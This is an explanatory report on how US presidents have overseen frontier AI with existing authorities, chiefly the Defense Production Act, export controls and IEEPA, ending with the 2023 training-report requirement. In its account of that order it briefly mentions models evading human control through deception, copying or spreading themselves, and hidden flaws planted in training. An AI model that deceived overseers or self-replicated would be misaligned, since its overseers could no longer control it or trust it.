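# Using the Defense Production Act and Other Existing Laws to Oversee AI in the United States

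## What it means to oversee AI with laws written for something else

The United States has no general federal law on the most capable AI models. Presidents of both parties have overseen those models with existing authorities, which are powers that Congress gave the executive for other purposes. The main ones come from export-control law, federal purchasing rules, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct, fund and survey industry for national defense. The alternative is an AI-specific statute, a law that sets duties for AI developers or creates powers over them.

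A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best models of its time. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOPs used measures the size of a training run. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page bipartisan draft of a federal framework for frontier AI. The law firm Spencer Fane describes it as a discussion draft, which is a step short of a bill. Meanwhile, officials are using existing laws. Miller (2026) reports in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* that panelists at a technology-policy conference that August described state attorneys general applying privacy and consumer-protection laws to AI incidents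 and the Trump administration using export controls to pressure AI companies.

### Four instruments, and who can undo them

The government can act through a statute, an executive order, an agency rule or a letter. These differ mostly in how many people must agree to put one into effect or end it.

A bill becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. After that, only another statute can change it, though a court can strike it down if it conflicts with the Constitution. Congress sometimes adds a sunset clause, which ends a law's powers on a set date unless Congress renews them.

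The president can issue an executive order alone. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, explains that orders customarily go through the White House budget office and the Justice Department, but that presidents have skipped this step for important orders without legal consequence. An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it immediately without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's in 2009. Congress can also cancel an order's legal effect if the order rests on a power that Congress delegated.

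An agency can make rules when Congress has given it power to fill in the details of a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It then publishes a final rule with its answers to the comments, and normally waits at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. The final rule binds people and courts as a statute does. To change or rescind a rule, an agency generally has to repeat this process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. A court can throw out a rule that is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's powers, and Congress can overturn one by a fast-track resolution. But the public-comment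 requirement has exceptions, including matters relating to contracts and any military or foreign affairs function. These exceptions leave a large gap for AI, because purchasing conditions and export controls can both fall under them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can skip all of this by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for a stated export. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the chip designer Nvidia. BIS sent it a letter on August 26, 2022, effective immediately, about sales of certain chips to China and Russia, and Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing five days later. *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes such letters as an informal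 tool that BIS uses more and more. Only the way BIS issues them is informal, and the company still needs the license. BIS can withdraw a letter about as easily as it can send one.

### Why an order needs a statute behind it

An executive order that tells federal officials how to do their jobs raises few legal questions, but one that compels a private company to act raises the long-standing question of whether the president has the authority to issue it. The governing case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

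In April 1952, with the Korean War under way and a national steel strike hours off, President Truman directed his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. The government's lawyers argued that the president had inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe. They did not rely on either of the two statutes that allowed seizures under certain conditions. One was the DPA, whose seizure procedure the government called "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president can give such an order only if a statute or the Constitution supplies the power. He found that neither did, and the Court ruled the seizure invalid.

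Later courts have relied more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight," where the outcome depends on events as much as on legal theory. Jackson put Truman in the weakest position because Congress had already set out ways to seize property and Truman had used none of them.

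So a president who wants to bind an AI developer has to find a statute and then argue that it covers the order. Most of the legal fights over AI orders are about whether the statute reaches that far. Richards notes that courts generally give presidents more leeway in interpreting statutes on national security and foreign affairs than on purely domestic matters. That may be one reason so much AI policy rests on defense and export laws. The more recent major questions doctrine limits presidents' leeway by requiring clear authorization from Congress for executive powers of vast economic or political significance.

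### Layering, conversion and drift

Political scientists have names for what happens when old rules are put to new uses. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen use a classification that Kathleen Thelen developed earlier with Wolfgang Streeck, and they credit parts of it to Eric Schickler and Jacob Hacker. It has three types of change besides displacement, their term for outright replacement.

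*Layering* means adding a new rule on top of or alongside an existing one without replacing it. Their example is a school system that adds vouchers. The neighborhood schools and their local funding stay in place, but over time the vouchers can undermine both.

*Conversion* means using an existing rule or institution for a new purpose without changing its text. The YMCA, for example, began with a mainly religious mission, but new leaders made it a general community organization as society grew more secular.

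*Drift*, the type they credit to Hacker, happens when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world around it has changed. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party deliberately allowed drift when it declined to shift parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there, which helped it stay in power.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs and safety tests to the Commerce Department. This requirement involved both conversion and layering. Its apparent legal basis was section 705 of the DPA, which officials had mostly used for one-time surveys of defense-related industries. Using that section to track the safety of a new technology, without changing its wording, was conversion. The requirement was also layering because it added a continuing duty to the survey power while leaving that power intact.

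The requirement's coverage could also drift, because a fixed reporting threshold applies to a different set of companies every year if nobody revises it. The threshold was about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3, and Morrison Foerster cites a report that officials had set it to exclude the models of 2023 and probably include the next generation.

These labels are imprecise. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that the theoretical work had left it unclear how to recognize drift, conversion and layering in real cases. van der Heijden (2011), in *Institutional Layering*, found that the concept of layering had gradually changed over 60 years of use. Still, Mahoney and Thelen offer a useful guess about when to expect each type. They expect reformers to add layers where opponents can block replacement. They think conversion is more likely where a rule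 leaves officials a lot of room for interpretation and few people can veto what they do with it. Both conditions exist in Washington, where a new AI statute can be blocked at many points in Congress, but a president can read an old statute broadly without anyone's prior consent.

### Durability and legitimacy

Two properties matter most when comparing measures made in such different ways. The first, *durability*, is how well a measure survives a change of president, a court challenge, an expiry date and neglect. Neglect is the easiest of these to miss because it leaves no document. If an agency fails to finish a rule, or stops reading the reports it collects, the measure has no effect even though nobody has repealed it.

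*Legitimacy* depends partly on law, meaning whether the measure has a clear legal basis and whether courts and Congress can review it. It also depends on conduct, meaning whether officials made the measure openly and whether it treats similar cases alike. An is-informed letter can have a good legal basis and still do badly on conduct, because it goes to one company and a competitor with a similar product may never get one.

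A measure can have one property without the other. A published executive order based squarely on a statute can be revoked on the next inauguration day, while an unpublicized letter might last for years because few people know there is anything to challenge. But the two properties are related, because public comment slows down both an agency making a rule and a later administration trying to repeal it.

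### What was on the shelf in 2024

In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI published a survey of existing authorities by Bullock and colleagues, who asked how much of a full oversight regime a president could build without Congress. They defined "oversight" as a system in which the government tracks and licenses both the hardware for frontier models and the models' creation, and licenses their release. They made the list overinclusive on purpose. It includes a 1934 provision, never used, that might let a president in a national emergency shut down devices that emit radio waves, possibly including data centers. The table draws on their account of the five authorities they found most promising.

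| Existing authority | What it lets the government do | What triggers it | Likelihood of use for AI oversight, as of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from companies, put government orders first in line, allocate materials, subsidize production | A tie to "national defense," which the act defines broadly; demands for information need no declared emergency | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
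| Export-control law | Require a license to export certain goods, software or data, or to show them to a foreign person in the US | An item on the control list, a restricted buyer, or a restricted end use such as weapons of mass destruction | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national | A declared national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Already in use; further use possible |
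| Purchasing conditions | Write safety terms into federal contracts | A company's wish to sell to the government, plus a "reasonably close nexus" between the terms and economical, efficient purchasing | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission powers | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; demand confidential business information for industry studies | For a suit, deception or a likely substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh; for a study, no suspicion of wrongdoing | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |

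The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual choice in an emergency. Bullock and colleagues cite a count in which it was the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 national emergencies since 1976. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The act does not cover personal communications or "informational materials." It is unsettled whether those materials include a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model runs on. If they do not, Bullock and colleagues think a president could use the act to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Biden's 2023 order also used IEEPA to require cloud-computing companies to identify their foreign customers, which drew much less protest than the training reports did. Bullock and colleagues attribute this partly to the president's greater authority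 over foreign dealings, and perhaps most of all to bipartisan agreement that China should not get advanced AI.

Even together, the five leave a lot uncovered. IEEPA applies only when a foreign party is involved. Export-control law generally does not reach software that its developer has already published, so it is poorly suited to open models. A developer can escape purchasing conditions by giving up federal money, although the government might make this harder by forbidding its contractors to deal with companies that refuse the terms. The Federal Trade Commission has little experience with anything like weapons risk. The DPA could in theory go furthest. Bullock and colleagues imagine the government allocating scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its licensing conditions, but they call this unprecedentedly aggressive and think it unlikely, since no administration has used the allocation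 power since the Cold War.

They conclude that existing authorities cannot deliver full oversight, which would probably take substantial new legislation, partly because the existing powers fall short. They also hold that, in the vast majority of cases, a president should not create a licensing program for a transformative technology without any say from Congress, even if an old statute could be read broadly enough to allow it.

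Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion by considering litigation. They examined a scheme in which developers would need government approval before releasing a model, and concluded that the major questions doctrine and other parts of administrative law would require Congress to pass a new statute first. They worry that even with a new statute, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, which partly explains why officials keep returning to the old laws.

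## The Defense Production Act and export controls before AI, 1950 to 2022

The two laws behind most federal action on AI come from the early Cold War. Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to get weapons built for the Korean War, and has repeatedly renewed it for fairly short periods. Peacetime export controls go back to 1949, but no dedicated statute was in force for most of the years between 1994 and 2018. Presidents of both parties had stretched both laws well beyond their original purposes before AI became an issue.

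### The titles that survived

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and President Truman signed the DPA that September. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a history written for Congress, traces the act to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Congress let four of the act's seven original titles expire in 1953: those on credit, labor disputes, wages and prices, and requisitioning property. The requisition title had contained the seizure procedure that Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome during the steel strike. The House and Senate committees that handle banking still oversee the act because the 1950 bill included such broad powers over prices and credit.

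Title I lets the president put government orders first. A company that receives a "rated" order must accept it, with limited exceptions, and fill it before its ordinary customers' orders. This is mostly routine. The Defense Department rates about 300,000 orders a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Title I also includes the power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which has long gone unused.

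Title III lets the president offer loans and loan guarantees, commit to buying a product before anyone makes it, subsidize domestic materials, or install equipment in private factories. Before making purchases or giving subsidies, the president normally has to find that industry won't supply the item in time without help. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony from a congressional analyst, found no apparent use of Title III from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. In 2024, the Defense Department had 56 active Title III projects.

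The COVID-19 pandemic made the act famous. Neenan and Nicastro cite a government audit's count of at least 73 uses of Title I against the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021. In April 2020, the health department used it for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. The Trump administration also gave vaccine makers priority for raw materials and used Title III to expand production of testing swabs. The Biden administration funded factories for tests and medical gloves. In each case, the government used the act to get more of a product made, or to get it sooner.

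Baker thinks Title I is ambiguous, even for this familiar use, about whether a company must accept an order for something it doesn't normally make. During the pandemic, officials and companies dealt with this case by case. General Motors and Ford, for instance, teamed up with companies that already made medical devices.

### Section 705

Title VII contains the act's general provisions, including definitions, protection for companies from antitrust suits over government-approved agreements, and the legal basis for reviewing foreign takeovers. It also contains section 705, which lets the government collect information and which the government later used to demand reports on AI training.

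Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." The president can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that the power "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defense.

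The phrase "in his discretion" gives a president a lot of room, but the link to enforcing or administering the act means that each request needs a connection to some other part of it. The word "includes" could introduce one example of a wide power or indicate what Congress thought the power was for. Lawyers would argue over these questions once the government applied the section to AI.

The section has safeguards. The president must issue regulations ensuring that, before an inquiry begins, someone with authority defines its scope and purpose, and that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials can't publish what it submits unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. A person who willfully refuses to comply faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine, which Congress last raised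 in 1992, would be negligible for a large AI developer, but the prison term might deter its executives.

The power in section 705 lasts while the act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter." But the act's general sunset clause also covers section 705, so it is unclear how much effect the two-year extension has.

### How "national defense" grew

Nearly every major power in the DPA depends on a link to "national defense," so the definition of that term largely determines how far the act reaches. The 1950 definition covered the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned" with defense. Congress has repeatedly widened it since. The table is based on the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

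| Year | What Congress added to "national defense" |
|---|---|
| 1953 | Construction, military assistance to foreign nations, and stockpiling |
| 1970 | Space |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster-relief law |
| 2003 | Protecting and restoring critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and help for foreign nations' critical infrastructure |

The definition now also covers energy production and "any directly related activity." In *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, an Army War College history, Bell traces the addition of energy production to Jimmy Carter's push for synthetic fuels.

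The 2003 and 2009 changes matter most for AI. The act defines critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. Its definition of homeland security includes reducing the country's vulnerability to terrorism. An administration worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or terrorism could therefore cite wording already in the act. Another 2009 amendment defined "critical technology" to include anything the president designates as essential to the national defense.

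This was layering, in the sense introduced earlier, because Congress added a new purpose each time and left the older ones in place. Since Congress did this by passing laws, the wider uses have a better claim to legitimacy than they would if a president had reinterpreted the old wording. Bell still thinks Congress went too far. He argues that the act has become a cure-all for national emergencies and is therefore worse at preparing the country for war, and he suggests removing emergency preparedness from the definition.

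### Surveys of industry, including one of AI

Before 2023 the government used section 705 mainly to survey industries, a more modest use than its wording suggests. In 2012 President Obama delegated the power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had already been using it for years. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out "industrial base assessments," usually at the request of the Defense Department or another agency. It sends companies in one industry a questionnaire on topics such as suppliers, finances, foreign competition and research, and then writes a report. BIS slides list surveys of rocket propulsion, printed circuit boards, and clothing and footwear. Another BIS survey, on defense supply chains, went to about 10,000 organizations.

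A 2011 survey of telecommunications companies shows how extensive such a questionnaire could be. The Defense Department wanted to know what risks the globalized telecom market posed to its systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to question about 900 companies and expected each to spend 14 hours answering, or 12,600 hours in total, according to its request for clearance, the *Supporting Statement*. BIS called the survey a "one-time only request" and said it had done about 42 such assessments in 20 years. It did not publish a notice of this survey for public comment because it already had a general clearance for such surveys, renewed every three years.

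The questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment*, stated that companies were legally required to respond and listed the penalties for not responding. It asked what equipment they had installed, how they updated its software, and whether they had found counterfeit parts or security anomalies in their networks. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described the survey as part of a hunt for Chinese cyber-spying, in a story the Washington Examiner ran as *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware*. The clearance request had described the survey more blandly, citing replacement cycles and best practices. According to a summary published with the *National Security Assessment*, 89 network operators supplied information. Only authorized government personnel can read the full report.

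This survey is probably the best precedent for using section 705 to ask about AI safety. The government went beyond measuring industrial capacity and made private companies disclose security problems in commercial systems, under threat of prosecution. But the survey covered a few past years and did not require companies to report again.

The Commerce Department had also studied AI itself. It released its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* in August 1994, according to *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995). The best-selling AI products at the time were "expert systems," programs that applied specialists' knowledge to tasks such as diagnosing equipment faults. The report's summary puts the world AI market at about $900 million in 1993. Of the 34 companies that answered a question about America's standing,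 17 said that its lead was eroding and that it was already behind in some areas. The department predicted that private companies would not pay for enough basic AI research, and complained that statistics on AI were too poor to support informed policy.

This study is a weaker precedent for using section 705 on AI than its place in Baker's list of BIS industrial base assessments may suggest. The summary cites two defense authorization acts as the basis for the study and doesn't mention section 705, and the study's questions were about competitiveness. As of 2021, BIS had not published another assessment of the American AI industry.

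Baker suggested in the brief that the government could use section 705 to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs, but warned of "challenge and controversy" if it questioned commercial companies with no ties to the defense industry. Baker wanted policymakers to debate the law's limits early and, if it reached too far, to amend it rather than leave it to the courts. Congress did not amend section 705 before the government used it on AI developers two years later.

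### An objection from a president, and two gaps

One of the strongest objections to section 705 came from President George H. W. Bush. In October 1992 Congress told the government to build a database on American industry and allowed it to use section 705 to collect the data. Bush signed the bill, but in his *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992* (Bush 1992) he wrote that collecting the data this way "would intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. He told agencies to ask companies to volunteer the information, and not to use subpoenas, search warrants or other intrusive methods for the database without his specific approval.

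Baker cites the statement as a general warning about section 705, but Bush's instruction was narrower, and he said in the same paragraph that agencies could keep using the section for other programs. So the statement is good evidence that compulsory peacetime surveys made even some presidents uneasy, but it does little to show that Bush thought them illegal.

The bill also revived the DPA, which had expired that March. The act had lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Both times Congress backdated the renewal to cover the gap. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 reauthorizations by 2023, many of them short stopgaps. This record suggests that powers based on the DPA tend to last, because Congress has always eventually renewed the act, but that nobody can rely on their being in force on a particular day. Backdating can restore the legal basis for a contract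 made during a lapse, but the Constitution doesn't let Congress retroactively make it a crime to have ignored a DPA survey.

### How export controls work

Export controls long predate their current statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act directs the president to control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, along with some less sensitive military items. It also covers shipments from one foreign country to another and some kinds of help that Americans give to foreign weapons programs and intelligence services. Most weapons come under a separate law, which the State Department administers.

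BIS carries out the 2018 act through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Exporters classify items using the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, such as electronics and computers. Each category has separate groups for equipment, materials, software and "technology," meaning the know-how to develop, make or use an item. Each entry gives a technical description, often with a numerical threshold, and the reasons for control. The exporter then checks those reasons against a chart of countries.

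Exporters usually don't need a license for items that aren't on the list. But BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organizations that can't receive even ordinary American goods without a license, and it restricts some uses, such as work on nuclear weapons, whatever the item. Showing controlled source code to a foreign person in the United States can also count as an export.

The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires agencies to take public comment and lets people challenge arbitrary rules in court. Companies can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. The exemption gives officials more freedom than most regulators have and lets them impose controls quickly, but it also weakens the kinds of review that legitimacy partly depends on.

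Under one large exemption, the regulations generally don't apply to software and information that someone has already "published," meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a program on an open website is enough. The exemption exists partly because a license requirement does little good once anyone abroad can download the file. It also avoids a constitutional problem, since requiring permission before publication is a prior restraint on speech, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. That constitutional problem became the subject of a long fight over encryption.

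### When code was a munition

Until the 1990s the government treated most strong encryption software as a weapon. The State Department included it on its munitions list, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a license. Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that using these rules to restrict private researchers' ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional, but the controls stayed in place.

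In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department said he did. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is a language programmers use to explain ideas to each other, so requiring a license to publish it was censorship. By then the department had also told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could export a textbook with encryption code printed in it without a license, but that he needed one to export a floppy disk holding the same code.

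A federal judge in San Francisco agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that year she found the State Department's licensing scheme unconstitutional. President Clinton had just ordered civilian encryption moved to the Commerce Department's list. The new rules let people export printed code but still required a license to put most encryption source code on the internet. They also excluded encryption from the usual exemption for published software. Bernstein challenged these rules and won again.

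The government appealed, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority held that the rules were a prior restraint that gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what scientists could publish, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not let rejected applicants go to court. It limited its ruling to human-readable encryption source code and did not hold that all software is speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something.

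In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case with a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion, so it was no longer binding. In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, the Commerce Department began allowing people to post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they told the government where it was. The case went back to the lower court, and the judge dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left the lower court to decide whether the new rules were valid.

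The encryption controls lasted for nearly a decade after the Cold War. Officials, rather than Congress or a final court judgment, ended the strictest of them, probably because software companies were complaining about lost sales and the government risked a final defeat in court. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government can license the publication of code, so this history offers only ambiguous support for either protecting or restricting AI models.

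### Seventeen years on emergency powers

Another weakness of the Commerce Department's encryption rules was that the statute behind them had expired. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a sunset clause and lapsed in 1994. Clinton kept the regulations in force under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law. Congress revived the act in November 2000, but only until August 20, 2001, when it lapsed again.

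Like Clinton, George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force, issuing Executive Order 13222 three days before the act was due to expire. IEEPA requires a foreign threat, and Bush named foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology once the act had expired, so the emergency was largely the result of Congress not renewing the act. Bush, Obama and Trump renewed the emergency every year until 2018.

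There was some precedent for this. Export-control law had also lapsed in 1976 and 1977, and President Ford had kept the rules in force under an older emergency statute. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the controls had remained in effect and upheld convictions for sending laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during that gap.

The arrangement still had drawbacks. Maximum fines under IEEPA were low until Congress raised them in 2006 and 2007. Export-enforcement agents lost the police powers that the old act had given them and had to get them from the US Marshals Service instead. But BIS kept granting and refusing export licenses much as before.

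This precedent shows better than the others how long a borrowed power can last. It lasted 17 years under three presidents because each of them wanted it, few exporters had much to gain from challenging it, and renewal took only a signature. It also reduced the pressure on Congress to fix a lapse that hardly anyone noticed.

In August 2018, Congress replaced the old act with one that has no expiry date, as part of that year's defense authorization law. The same law renewed the DPA only until September 2025, so a president who wanted to use it to oversee AI after that would need Congress to renew it again.

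### From "emerging technologies" to chips

The 2018 act also required officials to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and might need new controls. That November, BIS asked for public advice on 14 areas of technology. One was AI and machine learning, which BIS divided into 11 parts, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2018). Controls on this scale could have covered a large part of the field, but BIS never imposed them. The lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady observed in *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that BIS had not followed its notice with matching measures, possibly because such technologies are hard to define. BIS did introduce one very narrow control in January 2020, when it began to require licenses for certain software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images.

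Chips are easier to define than algorithms and much harder to copy, but the timing of controls on them was in dispute. In February 2020, CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* advised against expanding controls on AI chips yet. It argued that if the United States restricted chips without first restricting the equipment used to make them, countries such as China would build their own factories, and America and its allies would lose their advantage.

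On October 7, 2022, six weeks after sending Nvidia its letter about sales to China and Russia, BIS issued a general rule on China. The rule required exporters to get a license to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or equipment for its most advanced chip factories. It also limited the help Americans could give those factories and covered some chips made abroad with American technology. BIS put the rule into effect in stages over two weeks and took public comments afterward.

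The rule applied only to chips that met two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992. The second threshold was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. The A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

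Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the same chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, slow enough to need no license. The statute behind the rule had no expiry date, but BIS revised the original thresholds after about a year. In October 2023 it removed the data-speed threshold and rewrote the test for computing power.

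## The training-report requirement, October 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it concerned how federal agencies should study, buy and use AI, but section 4.2 led to duties for private companies (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The order cited the DPA as a whole, without naming a provision. BIS later relied on section 705, the information-gathering power, and critics disputed whether that section authorized the reporting requirement.

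### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a)(i) applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models." The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data that people haven't labeled), with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

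Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be that dangerous. The order covered "potential" models, so Commerce didn't have to prove that a model would be that dangerous before requiring a report. It also covered "intent to develop," so companies had to report their plans as well as their finished models.

A company had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the process against sophisticated attackers. Someone who tampers with the data or code during training could leave a hidden flaw in the finished model. The company also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them against physical theft and hacking. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

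The last subject was red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, and on whether it could find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

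The interim wording covered only testing "that the company has conducted." A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report, and section 4.2 did not require it to run the test.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) covered hardware. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. This requirement could apply to a cloud company that rented out chips and had no plans to train a model itself. The rest of section 4.2 used IEEPA instead of the DPA to set up a separate duty for cloud providers to report certain foreign customers.

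### How much computing was enough

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical thresholds in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the order covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the default threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Both counts included operations on whole numbers as well as FLOPs, so a company couldn't avoid the requirement by changing the kind of arithmetic it used.

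A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data center, exchanged data over a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

An example shows how large these numbers are. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, can do about 990 teraFLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations. (This is the "dense" rate, without the shortcut of skipping zeros.) No training run gets that much out of its chips, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a company has 50,000 H100s and gets 40 percent of their maximum speed:

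- Each chip does 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 3.96 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
- All 50,000 chips together do 3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 50,000 = 1.98 × 10¹⁹ per second.
- Reaching 10²⁶ takes 10²⁶ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.05 million seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run crosses the threshold after about 58 days.

With 10,000 chips the same run would take about 292 days, and with 1,000 chips, eight years. So in 2023 the general threshold could affect only companies that could devote tens of thousands of the best chips to one model for months. These were probably the leading developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, although the government has not published a list. A start-up that adapted someone else's model on a few hundred chips was far below the threshold.

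Even the leading developers may not have had a finished model above the threshold. As late as September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use." So for its first year, the requirement applied mostly to models that companies planned to build.

A well-funded university or a small biotechnology company could reach the biological threshold, since 100 H100s at the same efficiency would pass 10²³ operations in about 29 days. But it's unclear whether the order covered biological models. One trained only on protein sequences may not count as trained on "broad data," and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Yet the default threshold referred to "any model" that met it, which is hard to reconcile with those criteria.

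The cluster limit is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit rate, or about 50,500 at its 8-bit rate, which is twice as fast. The order didn't specify which rate to use. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could train a reportable model in about 29 days. The 50,000 chips in the example are below the limit at either rate, so their owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

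### The January 2024 survey

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law-firm note from the same day, reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at an event held by Stanford's Hoover Institution. Three days later, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), that companies "now must share this information" and must also report their large clusters.

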